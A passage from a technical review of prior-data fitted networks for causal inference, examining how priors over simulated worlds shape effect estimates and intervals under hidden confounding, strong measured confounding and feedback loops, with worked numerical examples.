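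The instrument model can also fail if the hidden cause influences the instrument. Ma and colleagues prove that, in a linear model that allows this influence, worlds with any other effect can produce the same observed distribution. Suppose the clinic tends to remind healthier patients, so that reminded patients have a $U$ that is 0.1 higher on average. If their treatment is still 0.5 higher, their outcomes are $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$ higher, and the estimated effect is $0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3$ instead of 0.2. If their treatment is only 0.05 higher, the same difference in $U$ gives an estimate of 1.2. A network trained only on valid instruments would narrow its interval around these wrong values as the data grew.

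### Do-PFN's mixed prior

Some of Do-PFN's training worlds have hidden confounders, and its final version uses graphs of up to ten variables. Each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes, passed through one of three nonlinear functions, plus noise. The treatment is binary. The network has to infer what it can about the graph from the dataset.

*Do-PFN* evaluates its network on six causal structures, with 100 simulated datasets each, and compares it with "Dont-PFN", a network trained on the same prior to predict ordinary outcomes instead of outcomes under intervention. Do-PFN predicted outcomes under intervention significantly better. The advantage disappeared in a further structure where the treatment was independent of the covariates, so observing a treatment and setting it have the same consequences. This is good evidence that the network learned to adjust for confounding from its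 training target, and not just from the variety of simulated worlds.

Do-PFN's accuracy was also close to that of DoWhy, a conventional causal-inference library that received the true causal graph. Do-PFN tended to predict slightly too high an outcome under both treatments. This made its outcome predictions less accurate, but the errors largely cancelled when it subtracted one prediction from the other to estimate an effect.

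In one of the six structures, a hidden confounder makes the effect non-identifiable, but Do-PFN again had a lower error than the ordinary regression methods. *Do-PFN* suggests that the data still contain some causal information that narrows down the possible effects. This may be true, because nonlinear mechanisms with additive noise sometimes leave such information in the data.

The result could also come from the prior alone. Suppose half the worlds are confounded with an effect of 0.2, half are unconfounded with an effect of 0.5, and the two kinds cannot be told apart from the data. A regression that always estimates 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.045. A network that always estimates 0.35 has half that error, 0.0225, even though it detects no trace of confounding. To separate the two explanations, one could test Do-PFN on pairs of worlds that are exactly observationally equivalent. If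 its advantage remained, traces in the data could not explain it.

Tests on two real datasets, smartphone sales and law-school admissions, provide less evidence about hidden confounding. The reference answers came from models that DoWhy fitted using a widely accepted causal graph. If that graph omits a confounder, the reference answers don't account for it, so Do-PFN could match them and still be wrong about the real effect.

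### What Do-PFN's uncertainty tests measure

Do-PFN's intervals were slightly too wide in the structures where the effect was identifiable. *Do-PFN* reports that in the structure where the effect was not identifiable, the output was much more spread out and had correct coverage. The paper concludes that the network captures the uncertainty from non-identifiability.

These intervals are for individual outcomes under intervention, not for the effect, and the two can differ greatly in noisy data. In the opening example, the prior without hidden confounders predicts that setting $T$ to 1 gives an outcome with mean 0.5 and variance 1, but the real outcome has mean 0.2 and variance 1.09. A 95% prediction interval, from −1.46 to 2.46, would still contain about 93% of real outcomes, while the interval for the effect would exclude the true effect.

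Uncertainty about the effect is hard to see in the outcome distribution for the same reason. Under the 50:50 prior, it adds only 0.0225 to an outcome variance of about 1.05, so a network could ignore it and still produce almost the same coverage plot.

The tests of Do-PFN had much less noise, so wrong effects should have been easier to notice. But the hidden cause also spread the outcomes. Its standard deviation was between 1 and 3, while that of the additive noise was at most 0.3. Units with the same treatment and covariates would therefore have had very different outcomes even with the effect known exactly, so a wide output in this structure is not enough to show that the network was uncertain about the effect.

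A more direct test would measure how often intervals from a distribution over the average effect contain the true value. *Do-PFN* estimates effects by subtracting the means of two outcome distributions, which gives a single number. It does not output the joint distribution needed to compute an interval for the average effect.

The weights and nonlinear functions in the tests also came from the same distributions as those in the training worlds. Training on the logarithmic penalty should produce correct coverage in such tests, and that coverage does not show what happens when hidden confounding is stronger than in training. *Do-PFN* lists mismatches between the prior and reality among the questions that need further study.

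### How wide the interval should be

Ma and colleagues object that a network like Do-PFN can return posteriors that are almost uninformative about the effect, however much data the user collects. But a wide interval is correct if the data do not determine the effect and the user has no other information.

The objection is stronger when the user does have other information. In a randomized trial, for example, the design rules out hidden confounding of the treatment. If a network still gives the confounded world a probability of 50%, its interval from 0.2 to 0.5 is correct under the prior but far wider than it needs to be for that user.

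Even a wide interval may be too narrow. With unlimited data, its width depends entirely on how the prior divides its probability among observationally equivalent worlds. If the prior gives the confounded world in the example a probability of 1% instead of 50%, a 95% interval can consist of the single value 0.5, which is as narrow as if the prior excluded hidden confounding.

The range of simulated confounding strengths matters in the same way. Suppose hidden confounding shifts the slope by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ across the simulated worlds that fit the data. With unlimited data, the 95% interval for the effect is then $0.5 \pm 1.96s$.

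| Standard deviation of the simulated shift | 95% interval for the effect | Contains the true effect of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 only | No |
| 0.1 | 0.30 to 0.70 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.11 to 0.89 | Yes |
| 0.5 | −0.48 to 1.48 | Yes |

These priors all fit the data equally well, so the data cannot show which is appropriate. If real shifts also follow a normal distribution but are typically three times as large as the simulated ones, the coverage of a 95% interval falls to about 49%. This happens even if the network reproduces the posterior exactly, in which case the error comes entirely from the prior.

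The data can reveal a measured confounder even when the prior makes it rare, so it poses a different problem from a hidden one. Ancestral-graph samplers represent hidden confounders explicitly, but this does not change how the probability is divided among equivalent worlds.

### Giving the network part of the graph

A user who knows something about the causal graph can use that knowledge to reduce this uncertainty. CausalFM accepts it in a coarse form. For example, a user who chooses its instrument model assumes that certain arrows and hidden causes do not exist, but does not have to specify how the covariates affect one another.

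*Do-PFN* tests the case where the graph is known in advance by training a separate network, Do-PFN-Graph, for each test structure, only on worlds with that graph. Do-PFN-Graph was no more accurate than a version of Do-PFN trained on many graphs of up to five variables, and the main version significantly outperformed it. But Do-PFN-Graph trained for only 5 hours, compared with 20 and 40 hours for the other two, so the result does not show that knowing the graph is useless. The comparison does not cover the width of intervals.

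Knowledge of the graph affects the interval only if it separates worlds with different effects. In the opening example, knowing that $Y$ does not cause $T$ changes nothing, because this is true in both worlds. Knowing that $T$ and $Y$ have no hidden common cause rules out the confounded world and moves the posterior from 50:50 to certainty that the effect is 0.5.

If that information is wrong, the user again gets the narrow interval that misses the true effect, and cannot detect the mistake from observational data on $T$ and $Y$. A safer design would let users express doubt, for example by assigning a 20% probability to a hidden confounder. The posterior would then keep that probability, and the interval would include both effects.

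### Bounds under a stated limit on confounding

Ma and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis to users who suspect that their assumptions are violated. This analysis calculates how far the true effect could be from the estimate if hidden confounding had at most a given strength. In the opening example, the effect lies between 0.3 and 0.7 if confounding shifts the slope by at most 0.2, and between 0.1 and 0.9 if the shift is at most 0.4. The conclusion that the treatment raises the outcome holds for any shift smaller than 0.5.

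Conventional methods usually require a new computation for each dataset, query and limit $\Gamma$ on the strength of confounding. In *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to return the bounds directly. It takes a dataset, a set of covariates, a treatment and $\Gamma$, and outputs two distributions, one for the lower bound on the average outcome and one for the upper bound.

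The trained network uses the marginal sensitivity model, in which knowing the hidden cause can change a unit's odds of treatment by a factor of at most $\Gamma$. If half of the units with given covariates receive the treatment, $\Gamma = 1.5$ keeps each unit's probability of treatment between 0.4 and 0.6.

Weighting each treated unit by 0.5 divided by its probability of treatment gives the average outcome if everyone were treated. The weights lie between 0.83 and 1.25 and must average 1. The average is highest when the top 40% of outcomes get the largest weight and the rest get the smallest, which raises it from 0 to 0.16. By symmetry, the lower bound is −0.16. With $\Gamma = 3$, the bounds are −0.42 and 0.42.

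Training is harder than for CausalPFN because a simulated world has a true effect but no ready-made bounds. Javurek and colleagues compute the upper bound by choosing the distribution of the hidden cause that maximizes

$$\text{average outcome} - \lambda \times \text{strength of confounding},$$

while keeping the observed distribution fixed. A large $\lambda$ allows little confounding and gives a tight bound, and lowering it step by step traces the bounds for increasing strengths. They prove that this sweep recovers the bound for every permitted strength, provided that the average outcome is linear in the distribution and the measure of confounding is convex. Starting each optimization from the previous solution made the computation 1.9 times as fast and more accurate.

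They trained the network on 10,000 simulated datasets of 1,024 rows each. On held-out simulated cases, its 90% intervals contained the true upper bound 90.3% of the time and the true lower bound 89.5% of the time. This is strong evidence that the intervals for the bounds are calibrated inside the training prior, but these figures don't measure coverage of the effect itself.

Javurek and colleagues considered predicting a distribution over the causal quantity itself but rejected the idea because the data determine the bounds, not where the true value lies between them. Any distribution inside the bounds would therefore come purely from the prior. Their design instead separates two kinds of uncertainty. The intervals around each bound shrink as data accumulate, while the gap between the bounds remains.

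The bounds can fail if real confounding is stronger than the stated limit. In the example, an analyst who chooses $\Gamma = 1.5$ gets bounds of −0.16 and 0.16. If the real strength is 3, the true average could be as high as 0.42, which even perfectly estimated bounds would miss. No check on observational data would reveal that $\Gamma$ was too small. The advantage over a hidden-confounder prior is that the user can see the assumption as a number and vary it. An analyst can report the smallest $\Gamma$ at which the conclusion changes and ask experts whether confounding that strong is plausible.

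The network might also estimate the bounds badly for unfamiliar outcome functions or for values of $\Gamma$ outside the training range. The marginal sensitivity model has exact formulas for the bounds, so an analyst can check the network's bounds against a conventional estimate on the same dataset. Most other sensitivity models lack such formulas, so checking the bounds requires the slower optimization that the network was meant to replace.

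### Learned warnings in panel data

A network could also be trained to flag the estimates that hidden confounding makes unreliable. Talupula and Sharma, of the company ProfitOps, try this in *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026). Panel data contain repeated measurements of the same units over time, such as sensor readings from factory equipment. For each treatment and outcome, their network, TCPFN, estimates an effect and also returns several scores, including

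- the probability that the true effect is zero;
- the strength of hidden confounding;
- the probability that the effect is identifiable.

The simulator provides the correct scores for training. In some of its worlds two variables are independent, in some one directly affects the other, and in some confounding produces the whole association. Talupula and Sharma rank possible causal arrows by multiplying the size of the estimated effect by the probability that the effect is not zero and by the probability that it is identifiable.

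TCPFN separated zero effects from real ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. Its Brier score, the mean squared error of its probabilities, was 0.04, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. On the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, an industrial process with 52 variables, its ranking of arrows had an AUROC of 0.96, while a conventional method fitted to that dataset reached 1.00. TCPFN did poorly at predicting how an effect changes over time. The correlation between its predicted trajectories and the true ones averaged near zero.

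The two worlds from the opening example produce identical data, so a network can do no better than report the prior probability that a dataset is confounded. No network could reach an AUROC of 0.99 on them. TCPFN's result therefore means that its simulated cases differ in ways that are detectable from the data. Worlds whose variables are independent are easy to recognize, and repeated measurements can also help.

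For example, suppose a treatment has no effect, but a hidden cause raises the outcomes of treated units by 0.3 at all times. The difference is then visible before the treatment starts, which is a sign of confounding. But the hidden cause might start at the same moment as the treatment, as when a machine fault prompts an operator to intervene and also changes the product. Outcomes then differ by 0.3 only after the treatment starts, just as they would if the treatment had caused the difference. A network can recognize the first case from the data, but in the second it has to rely on how often its simulator produced each explanation.

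The identifiability score has the same limit, because the simulator's label depends on the generator prior. Suppose a pattern in the data comes from a real effect in 99 simulated worlds for every one in which it comes from hidden confounding. A well-trained network will assign a real effect a probability of 99% whenever that pattern appears, even in a real factory where hidden confounding is behind half of such patterns.

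Talupula and Sharma describe the scores as learned heuristics without formal guarantees. A low score is a reason to investigate an estimate, but a high score cannot rule out confounding that the simulator rarely or never produced. In a factory, changing the treatment on a few randomly chosen machines would give direct evidence about the effect.

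## When the true world is possible but rare under the prior

Even if every confounder is measured, a generator prior can bias effect estimates when confounding is much stronger than in most of its simulated worlds. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, call this prior-induced confounding bias. Their measure of observed confounding is the average treatment effect (ATE) minus the raw difference between the two groups' average outcomes,

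$$\Delta = \text{ATE} - \big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=0]\big),$$

with outcomes rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to younger patients, who would have done better anyway. If treated patients' outcomes are 0.7 higher on average but the drug adds only 0.2, then $\Delta = -0.5$.

### Why simulated worlds seldom have strong confounding

If a treatment adds the same amount to everyone's outcome, the outcome is that amount plus a function $f(X)$ of the covariates and noise. The measure then becomes

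$$\Delta = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(X), \pi(X)\big)}{p(1-p)},$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability of treatment for units with covariates $x$, and $p$ is the share of units treated. Strong confounding requires $f$ and $\pi$ to rise and fall together, which seldom happens when a simulator draws them separately. For example, suppose each function is a straight line along a random direction in the space of $d$ independent covariates. The correlation between the two functions averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.2 for 25 covariates and 0.1 for 100.

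Melnychuk and colleagues drew 512 datasets of 10,000 rows each to measure $\Delta$ in the priors of the networks TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM. TabPFN's simulator has no treatments, so they added them. In all three priors, $\Delta$ was highly concentrated around zero, and they report a typical range of about −0.25 to 0.25 for TabPFN and CausalPFN. The spread changed little with the number of covariates, unlike under Gaussian-process priors.

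An analyst can detect this mismatch by adjusting for the measured covariates to estimate the ATE, subtracting the raw difference from it to estimate $\Delta$, and comparing that estimate with the simulator's range.

### How far the prior pulls the estimate

Suppose the raw difference is known exactly, so only $\Delta$ is uncertain. The prior on $\Delta$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the data give an estimate $\hat\Delta$ with standard error $s$. The posterior is then normal with

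$$\text{mean} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}\,\hat\Delta, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\sigma s}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}.$$

The table shows the posterior when the true value and the estimate are both −0.5. The last column gives the coverage of 95% intervals over repeated datasets from this world.

| Prior standard deviation | Standard error | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Coverage |
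|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.250 | 0.035 | About 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | −0.495 | 0.005 | 83% |
| 0.125 | 0.05 | −0.431 | 0.046 | 70% |
| 0.125 | 0.005 | −0.499 | 0.005 | 95% |

In the first row, the posterior mean is seven posterior standard deviations from the truth. The posterior's width depends only on $\sigma$ and $s$, so it does not widen when the prior and the data conflict. In the second row, the bias is still one posterior standard deviation, even with about 100 times as much data. A prior standard deviation of 0.125, which is closer to the range reported for TabPFN and CausalPFN, causes less bias.

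In this example, the problem disappears with enough data because the bias shrinks as $1/n$, while the interval's width shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of rows.

### Why more data may not restore coverage

A flexible model has to learn more than one number. It infers the average outcome at every covariate value under each treatment, then averages the difference between the two curves. Suppose its curves are too flat, and each lies a share $r$ of the way from the true curve to the raw average outcome of its group. The estimated effect is then

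$$(1-r)\,\text{ATE} + r\,\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=0]\big) = \text{ATE} - r\Delta.$$

Without confounding, the flattening does not affect the estimate. With $\Delta = -0.5$ and $r = 0.1$, the estimate is 0.05 too high. If the standard error is 0.02, a 95% interval based on that standard error contains the true value only about 29% of the time.

Flexible models learn curves slowly because they estimate each part mainly from nearby rows. If $r$ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, then with 100 times as many rows the bias falls from 0.05 to about 0.016, but the standard error falls from 0.02 to 0.002. Measured in standard errors, the bias grows from 2.5 to nearly 8, so the interval almost never contains the true effect. The estimate still converges to the truth, as the consistency theorem of Balazadeh and colleagues requires, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

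Melnychuk and colleagues explain that the bias can shrink too slowly in smooth models such as Gaussian processes, and that it never vanishes under some very rough priors. They say its exact size is intractable for PFNs.

The follow-up paper *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (Melnychuk, Javurek and Feuerriegel, 2026) proves that even a network that returns the exact posterior can converge this slowly. The prior alone can therefore cause the error, and imperfect training may add to it.

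A more varied prior may not help. The follow-up tested three later versions of TabPFN on worlds based on the first version's prior. The newer the version, the more slowly its error in the outcome function fell as rows were added. The follow-up links this to the newer versions' more varied priors, but the versions also differ in other ways, and each setting used only 24 simulated worlds.

### Sampling whole curves by repeated prediction

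Melnychuk and colleagues propose a repair that leaves the trained network unchanged. It draws samples of the outcome curves and the treatment-probability curve, then corrects the effect computed from each sample.

Whole curves are necessary because the width of the ATE interval depends on how errors at different covariate values are related. A PFN's separate distributions do not specify this relationship. The same distributions could describe curves that vary independently from point to point, curves that move up and down in parallel, or smooth curves.

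Martingale posteriors, a method introduced by Fong and colleagues, produce whole curves from repeated predictions:

1. Pick the covariates and treatment of a random row in the dataset.
2. Draw an outcome for them from the network's predictive distribution.
3. Add the new row to the dataset as if it were real, and update the predictions.
4. Repeat many times. The average predicted outcomes at the end form one sample of the outcome curves.
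5. Start again from the original dataset to get another sample.

The same steps, with the treatment as the quantity to predict, give samples of the treatment-probability curve.

A coin example shows why this works. After 6 heads in 10 tosses, with a uniform prior on the chance of heads, the predictive probability of heads is 7/12. If we simulate a toss from that probability, update the prediction and keep repeating these steps, the share of heads settles at a value that differs from run to run. Across runs, these values follow the exact posterior for the coin's chance of heads.

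The method requires a martingale property, meaning that adding a simulated row must leave the prediction unchanged on average. TabPFN violates this, so repeated updates can introduce bias. Running the network at every step is also slow. Melnychuk and colleagues therefore run TabPFN once and make the later updates with a copula, a formula for the dependence between variables. They used 100 steps and 100 samples in all experiments, although the sampled curves sometimes needed 300 steps or more to settle.

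Of the networks considered, only TabPFN predicts both outcomes and treatments. CausalPFN doesn't predict treatments, so its treatment probabilities have to come from TabPFN. CausalFM returns a distribution over individual effects, which the method cannot use.

### The one-step correction

The second stage uses the efficient influence function, which measures how much each row should shift the estimated effect when the curves are slightly wrong. For a sample with outcome curves $\tilde\mu_0$ and $\tilde\mu_1$ and treatment probabilities $\tilde\pi$, each row receives the value

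$$\xi = \tilde\mu_1(x) - \tilde\mu_0(x) + \frac{t - \tilde\pi(x)}{\tilde\pi(x)\,(1-\tilde\pi(x))}\,\big(y - \tilde\mu_t(x)\big).$$

The first two terms are the uncorrected effect. The last term adds the row's prediction error, weighted more heavily if the row's treatment was unlikely given its covariates. The program averages $\xi$ over the rows with random weights (a Bayesian bootstrap), and the averages from all samples form the corrected posterior.

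Suppose half of the patients with certain covariates receive the drug and their true average outcome is 1.0, but a sampled outcome curve predicts 0.9. The treated patients' outcomes exceed the prediction by 0.1 on average. They make up half the group and each has a weight of 2, so the correction adds 0.1, which removes the error. If the sampled treatment probability is 0.55 instead of 0.5, the weight falls to about 1.82, so the correction adds only 0.091 and leaves an error of 0.009. The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the outcome and treatment-probability curves, so it can be small even when neither curve is very accurate.

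Melnychuk and colleagues use a theorem by Yiu and colleagues to show when the corrected posterior matches the large-sample distribution of an efficient conventional estimator. In that case, 95% credible intervals have approximately 95% coverage in large samples, whatever the prior on $\Delta$. The theorem has three conditions:

- The error in the outcome curves times the error in the inverse treatment probabilities must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 rows, for example, the product should be well below 0.01.
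- The outcome errors must be bounded, and the sampled treatment probabilities must stay away from 0 and 1.
- The sampled functions must not be too flexible. Splitting the data between learning the curves and estimating the effect can replace this condition, with some further requirements.

### Tests with strong and weak confounding

The synthetic experiments used 25 covariates and $\Delta \approx -0.5$, well outside the usual range of the priors. In each of 40 runs, Melnychuk and colleagues recorded the fraction of the posterior that lay below the true effect. For a calibrated method, these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and that of an even spread (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). With 40 runs, a perfectly calibrated method would have an average distance of about 0.14 by chance and would exceed 0.21 about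 one time in twenty.

| Method | 100 training rows | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN, uncorrected | 0.965 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CausalPFN, corrected | 0.695 | 0.510 | 0.600 | 0.865 | 0.970 |
| TabPFN, uncorrected | 0.920 | 0.590 | 0.550 | 0.390 | 0.335 |
| TabPFN, corrected | 0.860 | 0.350 | 0.340 | 0.825 | 0.830 |

A distance of 1.000 means that the true effect was at the same extreme end of the posterior in every run. If the intervals were only too narrow, they would miss on both sides and the distance would be about 0.5, so uncorrected CausalPFN was also biased in a consistent direction. The correction helped both networks with up to 1,000 rows, but even the best corrected result was clearly miscalibrated.

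With 5,000 or more training rows, the correction made TabPFN much worse. The paper's text says the correction always improves calibration up to 5,000 rows, but its figures contradict this for TabPFN at 5,000.

The remainder term, $\sqrt{n}$ times the product in the theorem's first condition, helps explain the reversal. For TabPFN it generally fell as the training set grew, then rose again above about 5,000 rows, so the large-sample guarantee fails in practice for large training sets. The error in the inverse treatment probabilities was lowest at 1,000 rows and then grew, because TabPFN estimated probabilities near 0 and 1 poorly. Melnychuk and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the networks rather than the repair, and that current PFNs are mainly useful for medium-sized datasets.

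IHDP, a benchmark with 672 training rows per split, is a weaker test because $\Delta$ is only about −0.02. Correcting CausalPFN increased the total variation distance between its posterior and the efficient estimator's distribution from 0.239 to between 0.303 and 0.319. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For TabPFN, the distance ranged from 0.279 to 0.332 before the correction and from 0.271 to 0.430 after it. The calibration distances were between 0.04 and 0.14 for all methods. A perfectly calibrated method would average about 0.09 over 100 independent runs, so these differences are little evidence about the correction's effect.

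The 77 ACIC 2016 datasets have 4,802 rows each and varying levels of confounding. With TabPFN, one of the two corrected versions came closest to the efficient distribution in 71% of runs, and one of the two uncorrected versions did in 29%. On calibration, a corrected version did best 57% of the time and an uncorrected version 43%.

The comparison for CausalPFN included two corrected versions and one uncorrected version, so a corrected version would be best calibrated about 67% of the time by chance. The actual shares were 69% and 68% at the two temperature settings tested, which is no real sign of a benefit. However, most of these datasets had an absolute $\Delta$ below 0.25. When the absolute $\Delta$ was about 0.25 or more, the correction almost always improved both networks, as the theory predicts.

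### Building the correction into training

The follow-up by Melnychuk, Javurek and Feuerriegel avoids the repeated predictions by changing the training data. Label correction replaces the true effect in each training example with a corrected estimate computed from the simulated data and the simulator's true curves. Prior correction instead changes the simulated worlds by adding $\lambda/\pi(x)$ to the treated outcome curve and subtracting $\lambda/(1-\pi(x))$ from the untreated one, with a random $\lambda$ for each world, and by slightly shifting the covariate distribution. These changes make strong confounding more common.

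They tested both on worlds that were possible but rare in training. The training simulator drew the treatment and outcome functions independently. For the test, they added 1.5 times the untreated outcome function to the log-odds of treatment, or subtracted it, so that treatment depended strongly on the expected outcome.

Both corrected networks often had smaller errors than the standard one, but only with at least 1,024 rows for five covariates and 2,048 rows for ten. As the data grew, all the networks' posteriors moved further from the efficient estimator's distribution. At the largest size with five covariates, the total variation distance was 0.96 for the standard network and 0.86 for the prior-corrected one, so both posteriors overlapped little with that distribution. On ordinary worlds from the training prior, the distance was larger for the prior-corrected network, at about 0.4 compared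 with 0.25 to 0.3 for the standard one.

These results come from one trained network of each kind per setting, and the study does not compare them with the repair applied after training.

### What the repair cannot fix

The correction adjusts only for measured covariates. In the earlier example with a hidden confounder, where the true effect was 0.2 and the observed slope 0.5, a corrected posterior would still settle around 0.5. Melnychuk and colleagues applied their method to lockdowns in the first half of 2020, using 264 observations from several countries. The corrected posteriors agreed best with conventional estimates, but both use the same correction and assume no hidden confounding, so their agreement is not a test of that assumption.

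The repair also needs overlap, which means each treatment has a reasonable chance of occurring at every covariate value. If only 1% of older patients receive a drug, each treated older patient's prediction error gets a weight of 100, and a few people can dominate the estimate. Melnychuk and colleagues raise treatment probabilities below 0.05 to 0.05, which caps the weight at 20. With this cap, the correction removes only about a fifth of the error in the treated outcome curve for these older patients.

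Finally, the network has to learn the outcome and treatment functions well enough that the product of their errors becomes small. If the real functions belong to a family absent from training, both errors may stay large no matter how many rows the analyst collects. The correction would then leave a bias that the interval does not reflect.

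## Feedback loops and networks that assume there are none

In a feedback loop, a variable affects itself through other variables. For example, one gene may switch on a second gene whose protein switches off the first. Nearly all the generator priors described so far exclude such loops, usually because they draw their worlds from DAGs. These priors therefore assign zero probability to any real system with a loop.

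### Loops at equilibrium and over time

Consider two variables that affect each other:

$$X = 0.5\,Y + N_X, \qquad Y = 0.5\,X + N_Y,$$

where the noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. These equations can describe an equilibrium. Each unit, such as a cell, has its own fixed noise values, and $X$ and $Y$ adjust to each other until both equations hold. A disturbance to $X$ returns after one trip round the loop at $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ of its original size, so the adjustments die out. Solving the equations gives

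$$X = \frac{N_X + 0.5\,N_Y}{0.75}, \qquad Y = \frac{N_Y + 0.5\,N_X}{0.75}.$$

The loop can also run through time, with $X_t$ depending on $Y_{t-1}$ and $Y_t$ on $X_{t-1}$. *Mask2Cause* (2026) explains that a summary graph with one node per variable may then contain a cycle, but that the graph with a separate node for each variable at each time is acyclic because causes come before their effects.

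At equilibrium, $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of 0.8, but if the noise is instead drawn afresh at every time step, $X_t$ and $Y_t$ are independent because they depend on entirely different noise terms. A network that received one snapshot per unit would then find no connection, although raising $X$ by 1 and holding it there raises $Y$ by 0.5.

### Why simulators leave loops out

A program can compute every variable in a DAG in a single pass by computing causes before their effects. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026) notes that a cyclic SCM generally needs an iterative solver, unless every loop includes a time lag.

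The solver may also have no suitable answer to find:

- With slopes of 2 and 0.5 in place of the two slopes of 0.5, the equations contradict each other for almost all noise values.
- The equations $X = 2\tanh(Y)$ and $Y = X$ have three solutions, 0 and about ±1.92, so the designer needs a further rule to choose one.
- With two slopes of 2 there is one solution, but a disturbance quadruples on each trip round the loop, so a real system would not settle there.

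Linear loops are easier to simulate. *MapPFN* (Sextro, Kłos and Dernbach, 2026) generates linear worlds with the formula $\mathbf{z} = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{W})^{-1}\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, where $\mathbf{W}$ contains the slopes and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ the noise. The paper uses this formula only for DAGs, but it also works for loops whenever the inverse exists, although the designer still has to check stability.

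MapPFN, the main network in its paper, predicts how switching off a gene changes the activity of other genes in a population of cells. The paper lists cycles among the characteristic properties of real gene networks. But the simulator SERGIO requires acyclic graphs, so the weakest arrow in each cycle is deleted before simulation.

On real melanoma cells, the network trained only on simulated data had a root-mean-square error of 0.32 for average gene activity, compared with 0.11 for predicting no change. Fine-tuning on real data reduced the error to 0.09. The missing loops may have contributed to the original error, but the simulated cells probably differ from real ones in many other ways, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

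### What an acyclic posterior concludes

In the equilibrium example, both variables have a variance of about 2.22 and their covariance is about 1.78, so the regression slope of $Y$ on $X$ is 0.8. Setting $X$ replaces its equation and breaks the loop, which leaves $Y = 0.5x + N_Y$, so the effect is 0.5 per unit. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) also makes the point, for general slopes, that feedback changes the observed association but not the effect of setting $X$ on $Y$.

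Two acyclic Gaussian models reproduce the observed distribution exactly.

| | Real loop | $X \to Y$ | $Y \to X$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression slope of $Y$ on $X$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average of $Y$ after setting $X$ to 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Average of $X$ after setting $Y$ to 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.6 |

If the prior treats the two directions symmetrically, the exact posterior keeps half its probability on each. With more data it concentrates on two effects, 0.8 and 0, and leaves almost no probability near the true value of 0.5. A 95% interval from 0 to 0.8 would contain the true value only because it spans two wrong answers. As with a reversed arrow, no check on observational data could reveal the error.

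A prior with hidden confounders does better here, even if all its graphs are acyclic. It can include a world in which $X$ affects $Y$ with a slope of 0.5 and a hidden cause produces the rest of the covariance. That world correctly predicts the effect of setting $X$ but wrongly implies that setting $Y$ leaves $X$ unchanged.

Adding loops to the prior would not identify the effect either. Suppose $Y$ affects $X$ with slope $a$ and $X$ affects $Y$ with slope $b$. If the noise variances are unknown, the loop reproduces the observed distribution whenever

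$$a = \frac{0.8 - b}{1 - 0.8\,b}.$$

For every effect $b$ between −1 and 1, this gives a loop in which disturbances die out. For example, an effect of −0.5 fits if $Y$ raises $X$ by 0.93 per unit. As with hidden confounding, the exact posterior would stay wide and its shape would come from the prior.

### Data that would expose the loop

Non-Gaussian noise narrows the possibilities. Madaleno, Pereira and Markham (2026), in *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles*, explain that observational data from such linear models determine everything except some details inside the feedback loops. In the example, solving each equation for the other variable gives a second loop with the same distribution:

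$$Y = 2X - 2N_X, \qquad X = 2Y - 2N_Y.$$

The data therefore leave two possible effects, 0.5 and 2. Disturbances grow in the loop with an effect of 2, so an analyst who assumes the system is stable can rule out that value.

A posterior restricted to acyclic worlds can become more misleading with data from a feedback loop. Suppose the prior contains only acyclic linear worlds with non-Gaussian noise, and the noise terms in the real loop have the same non-Gaussian distribution. By symmetry, the two directions then fit equally badly on average, but in any one dataset, one fits better by chance. If the difference in log-likelihood has a standard deviation of 0.1 per row, its total over 10,000 rows has a standard deviation of 10. In about three datasets in four, the posterior would then give one direction a probability above 95% and settle on an effect near 0.8 or 0.

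Experiments give clearer evidence of feedback, because no acyclic model, with or without hidden confounders, allows setting $X$ to change $Y$ and setting $Y$ to change $X$. But data on only one of these interventions can make an acyclic posterior overconfident. Suppose a dataset combines 1,000 observational rows with 1,000 rows in which an experimenter set $X$ to values with the same spread. The slope is 0.8 in the observational rows and 0.5 in the experimental ones, but without hidden confounders the model $X \to Y$ requires the same slope in both. The exact posterior still puts nearly all its probability on $X \to Y$, with a 95% interval for the effect from about 0.62 to 0.68. Comparing the two slopes would reveal the mismatch, but training only on acyclic worlds would not have encouraged a network to learn that check.

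Time stamps help if the measurements are frequent enough. In the lagged version, regressing each variable on the previous values of both recovers the two slopes of 0.5. But a loop that settles within minutes appears to act within a single time step if the measurements are daily. The simulator in *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (2026) includes arrows within a time step but requires them to be acyclic, so it excludes this case. Stith and colleagues describe another network pre-trained on time series, by Kougioulis and colleagues, but that network predicts a graph directly rather than returning a posterior.

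### GFlowNets without the acyclicity mask

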